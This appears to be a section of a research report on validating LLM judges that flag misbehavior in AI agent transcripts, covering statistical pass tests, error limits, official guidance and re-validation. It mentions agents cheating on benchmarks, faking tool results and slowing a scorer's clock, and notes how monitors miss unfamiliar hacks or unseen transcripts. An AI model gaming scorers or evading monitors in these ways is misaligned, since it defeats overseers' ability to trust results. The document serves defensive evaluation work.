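Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with people into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label a random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each item, the evaluator calculates what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the judge, and what share chose the same label as the person set aside.
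3. Whoever has the higher share wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. Let ρⱼ be the share of items the judge wins and ρₚ the share the person wins.
4. A one-sided t-test checks whether ρⱼ > ρₚ − ε. The margin ε favors the judge because it is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
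5. The evaluator repeats this for each person, with a correction for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins the comparison with at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts label 100 transcripts, and the judge disagrees with one of them on 20. The other two experts both side with that expert on 9 of these, both side with the judge on 6, and split on 5. The judge wins or ties on 91 transcripts and the expert on 94, so the judge's rate is 0.03 lower. If the comparisons with the other two experts give the same result, the judge passes easily with a margin of 0.2. With a margin of 0.1, each comparison has a p-value of 0.037. The judge fails because the correction requires 0.027 or less.

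The choice of margin can therefore decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets, nearly all passed with margins above 0.3 and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. They let evaluators choose any margin they can justify, and mention the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. For misbehavior judges, those consequences should matter more than the price of hiring experts, because a missed case does the same harm however much the experts charge.

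Rare misbehavior causes a more serious problem, because the judge and the experts tie on nearly every item. Suppose three experts label 100 transcripts correctly and find misbehavior in 13. A judge that never flags anything trails each expert by only 0.13, so it passes with a margin of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose weighting each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. The 13 transcripts with misbehavior then carry half of the total weight, so the judge trails by 0.5 and fails.

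The correction needs enough transcripts that show misbehavior. If only one of the 100 does, it gets half the weight, and the whole sample gives about as much information as four equally weighted transcripts. If none does, the correction has no effect. Evaluators of misbehavior judges therefore need to enrich the sample with misbehavior, even though 50 to 100 random items may be enough for common labels.

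The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange for long transcripts. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It then uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement in the mixed group with agreement in the all-human group. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by no more than 10%.

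A judge that never flags anything is much less likely to pass this version, because alpha corrects for chance agreement. Suppose 10% of runs involve misbehavior, and each of three people catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 1% of the benign runs. Replacing one of them with a judge that never flags lowers alpha from 0.80 to 0.37, far more than the permitted loss of 0.02.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 35% of model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. On one image dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 judge setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar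 and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

None of the 20 datasets contained agent transcripts. Even on transcripts, a pass would show only that the judge could replace another annotator like those in the sample. A judge can still pass if it misses a kind of hack that every annotator also misses.

### Limits fixed in advance

Evaluators can also set limits on the judge's errors before seeing any results, so they aren't tempted to loosen them for a model they favor. *Hacking or Just Failing?*, for example, required a judge to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 for separating exploits from honest failures with inflated scores, and to flag at most 20% of honest failures.

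Gemini passed, although the confidence interval for its AUROC extended below the limit. There was no minimum for recall, so Gemini also passed under the narrow definition of manipulation, even though it caught only 6 of 14 exploits. Applying each limit to the worse end of the confidence interval would have prevented a pass on such a small sample. Testing on known exploits, whatever the limit, could not have shown that Gemini would miss the unfamiliar one.

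Some evaluators base the false positive limit on available staff time, as METR did when it chose 5%. If an agent does 10,000 runs a day and staff can read 50 false alarms, the false positive rate must be 0.5% or lower. This limit keeps the workload manageable but allows any number of misses, so it is useful only with a minimum recall at the same threshold. METR considers judges useful where people can check some false positives, but sees much room for improvement where very few are acceptable.

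### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice on transcript judges comes from CAISI, which described its own practices in late 2025. Parts of them came up earlier, but together they form a procedure for developing a judge:

- Start with reviewer models that flag too much. CAISI told some to flag any internet search, and others to flag any successful solution that differed from the expected one.
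- Refine the rubric by having people read flagged runs, especially those on which the reviewer models disagree.
- Supply the intended solution and state whether the agent succeeded. CAISI took solutions from the benchmarks themselves, such as the official fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.
- Combine the scores of several models, in the final system as well as during development.
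- Store the human labels so that they can serve to validate later versions.

CAISI also found that clearer instructions for the agents reduced the judges' false alarms. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software through known flaws, the old rules forbade looking up any more information about those flaws. CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download the software's source code, as human researchers do, so the new rules explicitly allow it.

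These practices help people build a better judge, but they don't set a minimum accuracy. The stored labels can show whether a judge meets such a minimum only if they cover a random sample of unflagged runs as well as flagged ones, and only if nobody used those runs to write the rubric.

Later guidance is more general. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, represents the views of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias and calibration, but it sets no sample size or pass mark. Much of this advice still applies to agents, but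 the document excludes agent evaluations and tests of how models tend to behave, so misbehavior judges fall mostly outside its scope.

The Network also recommends using the same grader for every model, so that differences between graders don't affect the comparison. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a single judge can have different error rates for different agents.

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to validate and secure monitors. The agencies also recommend having people and AI systems attack control measures before deployment to find weaknesses, and rehearsing incident response. Rehearsals might have helped OpenAI's staff respond to the early alert before the Hugging Face attack.

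The closest thing to a legal requirement is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Network, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. These requirements apply to the evaluation as a whole, but a developer whose results depended on a judge with unknown error rates would find it hard to demonstrate internal and external validity.

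### A standard for each use

A single pass mark cannot suit every use of a verdict, because an error that is harmless in one can be serious in another. The Network makes this point about hiring software, where a business might favor recall to avoid missing strong candidates or precision to filter out weak ones. The table lists a proposed standard for each of the five uses.

| Use | What to limit | Sample to label | How strict to be |
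|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing runs for people to read | Misses, at a workload staff can handle | Misbehaving runs found without the judge, and random unflagged runs | Lenient for finding cases, strict for reporting that there are none |
| Estimating how common a behavior is | Uncertainty of the corrected estimate | Random runs by each agent | Interval narrower than the difference being reported |
| Voiding scores | False alarms on legitimate successes, and differences between agents | Runs that passed the scorer, for each agent | Total error well below the score differences being reported |
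| Blocking actions | Misses of serious harm, and false blocks per run | Real actions and deliberate attacks, with only the information available beforehand | Strictest for irreversible actions |
| Training | Misses on the current model's attempts | New random attempts throughout training | Pause when recall falls below a set limit |

A judge that only chooses which runs people read can be fairly bad and still save a lot of work. If 1% of runs contain misbehavior, a person who reads 100 random runs will find about one case. If the judge has a recall of only 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, a person who reads 100 of its flagged runs will find about nine. Whenever a judge's recall exceeds its false positive rate, misbehavior is more common in the runs it flags than in a random sample.

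Reporting that a behavior is absent requires much more validation. If a judge screens 10,000 runs and human reviewers confirm none of its flags, the highest plausible rate of the behavior is about 3 / (10,000 × recall). That is 0.04% if the judge's recall is 80% and 0.15% if it is 20%. If nobody has measured the recall, this result gives no upper limit on the rate.

For a judge that blocks actions, the false positive rate per action can be misleading, because a run may contain hundreds of actions. Anthropic's judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions. If such errors were independent, a run with 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. That rate is acceptable when the agent can try another route, but not when each block stops the work until a person responds. The required recall should also depend on what the judge would replace. Anthropic's judge would have failed a requirement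 to stop 95% of dangerous commands, but it still did far better than people answering permission prompts.

Validation done before training is the least informative because the model then adapts to the judge, as Wong and colleagues' results showed. A developer should therefore decide before training how often people will label new attempts and what result would lead the developer to stop the run.

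### A judge that voids benchmark scores

Suppose an evaluator compares agents on a benchmark and counts a run as a failure if the judge flags it for cheating. Only runs that passed the scorer matter, since voiding a failed run changes nothing. Let g be the share of runs that succeed legitimately and h the share that pass by cheating. With R for recall and F for the false positive rate on legitimate successes:

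error in the reported score = h × (1 − R) − g × F

The next table gives the error in percentage points, assuming that half of all runs succeed legitimately and that the judge's recall is 87%.

| Runs that pass by cheating | Error with no judge | Error with a 5% false positive rate | Error with a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | +0.7 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| 4% | +4.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | +10.0 | −1.2 | +0.8 |

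When cheating is rare, a judge with a 5% false positive rate distorts the score more than the cheating does. In this example, automatic voiding makes the score more accurate only if more than about 2.2% of runs pass by cheating. This supports CAISI's suggestion that evaluators find and discard violations by hand when they are rare, and consider automatic failures when they are common.

Suppose the evaluator wants to report two-point differences between agents, and decides that neither false alarms nor missed cheating may move a score by more than half a point. A false positive rate of at most 1% keeps false alarms within this limit. The recall needed depends on how common cheating is. If 4% of runs pass by cheating, recall must be at least 87.5%, but if only 0.7% do, 29% is enough.

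By the earlier calculation, showing that the false positive rate is below 1% takes 299 legitimate successes with no false alarms. The evaluator needs that many for each agent, since a judge that wrongly flags one agent more often than the others will change the ranking. The sample should also include solutions that differ from the intended one, because a judge that has been given the intended solution is most likely to misjudge those.

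Having a person confirm each void often takes less work than labeling 299 successes. In 1,000 runs with 4% cheating, a judge with a 5% false positive rate flags about 60 of the runs that passed, so confirming voids takes less work until the agent has done about 5,000 runs. If the reviewers make few mistakes, the evaluator then needs to limit only the judge's misses. Reviewers should read the flagged runs mixed with unflagged ones, without seeing the verdicts, so that they don't just accept the judge's opinion. Publishing the score before and after voiding lets readers see how much the voids change it.

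### What a validation report should contain

Readers can apply a use-dependent standard only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. A validation report should include:

- The definition of the misbehavior, with borderline cases, and the judge's prompt, threshold and exact model version.
- Who labeled the runs, what they knew about the tasks, and whether they had seen the judge's verdicts.
- How well people agreed before they discussed their disagreements, and on how many runs.
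- Results on runs that nobody used to develop the judge. KnownLieBench's held-out conversations came from combinations of instructions and customer trust that the developers had not used, and people labeled them only after the prompt was final.
- The number of unflagged runs that people read at random, and what they found.
- Recall and false positive rate for each agent family and for short and long transcripts, with the number of runs in each group.
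- Confidence intervals that allow for repeated runs of the same task.
- How often the judge refused or gave an unusable answer, and how the software treated those runs.
- The changes that will trigger a new validation.

A judge's malformed answers are easy to overlook. When Claude Haiku 4.5 regraded KnownLieBench conversations, the software counted malformed answers as "no lie". Excluding those answers reduced the average difference between Haiku's lie rates and GPT-5.1's from 6.8 to 5.4 percentage points.

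A judge tested separately on many groups will pass some by luck. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each setting separately, correcting for the number of comparisons, and reporting how many settings the judge passed.

Readers may also want to check individual verdicts. *Transect* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a tool for this. AISI warns that models' judgments of transcripts can be wrong or misleading, so reviewers need to see the supporting passages and how the automated analysis was produced.

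### When to validate again

If only the judge changes, the old labels are still correct. The evaluator can test the new version on the stored held-out runs at little cost after a change to the judge's model, prompt or threshold, or to a model that prepares the transcripts. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so it helps to use a dated version where one is available, as KnownLieBench does.

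Changes to the agent or its work usually require new labels. A new agent may cheat in ways that the stored runs don't contain, and new tasks may allow legitimate solutions that look suspicious. Much longer runs also need new labels. Even a small change to the agents' instructions can matter, since CAISI's false alarms fell when it rewrote its rules. If the agent's reasoning becomes unavailable, the evaluator can first remove it from all the stored runs, including the honest ones, and measure how much the judge's results change.

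Some problems should trigger a new validation even if nobody has knowingly changed anything, such as an obvious case that the judge missed, a sudden change in the share of runs it flags, or a rise in refusals. A lower flag rate could mean that agents are behaving better or that the judge no longer recognizes their misbehavior, and only human labels on recent runs can show which.

### Objections to strict requirements

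The strongest practical objection to strict validation requirements is that they would leave most transcripts unread. Human labels are expensive, agents change often, and few judges could meet a strict standard before the next model came out. METR's investigation used an unvalidated judge and would have failed almost any such standard, but the judge led people to the faked tool results.

This is a good argument against requiring full validation before using a judge to search for misbehavior, but a much weaker one for letting an unvalidated judge void scores or support a claim that agents behaved well. An evaluator can start searching immediately, have people confirm what the judge finds, and add their labels to a sample that includes random unflagged runs. Voiding scores and supporting claims of good behavior can wait until that sample is large enough to validate the judge.

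Another objection is that labeled sets measure the wrong thing. METR considers good results on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. A judge can do well on known hacks but miss unfamiliar ones, or lose points for not flagging behavior that matters little in practice.

Given METR's point, a score on one public set cannot be the condition for using a judge. Labels are still useful, and METR itself considers MALT useful as one part of a risk assessment. A judge that gives a suspicion score of 0 to an agent that slowed the scorer's clock should not be used to void scores, however well it performs on average. A fair requirement would include a small set of obvious cases that no judge may miss, along with runs from the setting where the judge will be used.

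Validation also requires evidence that labeled runs cannot provide, such as results from deliberate attacks on the judge and records that the agent cannot alter. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (November 2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims about their monitors, such as the claim that they cover every internal deployment. A labeled set cannot test that claim, and even an excellent judge will miss an attack if it never receives the transcripts.
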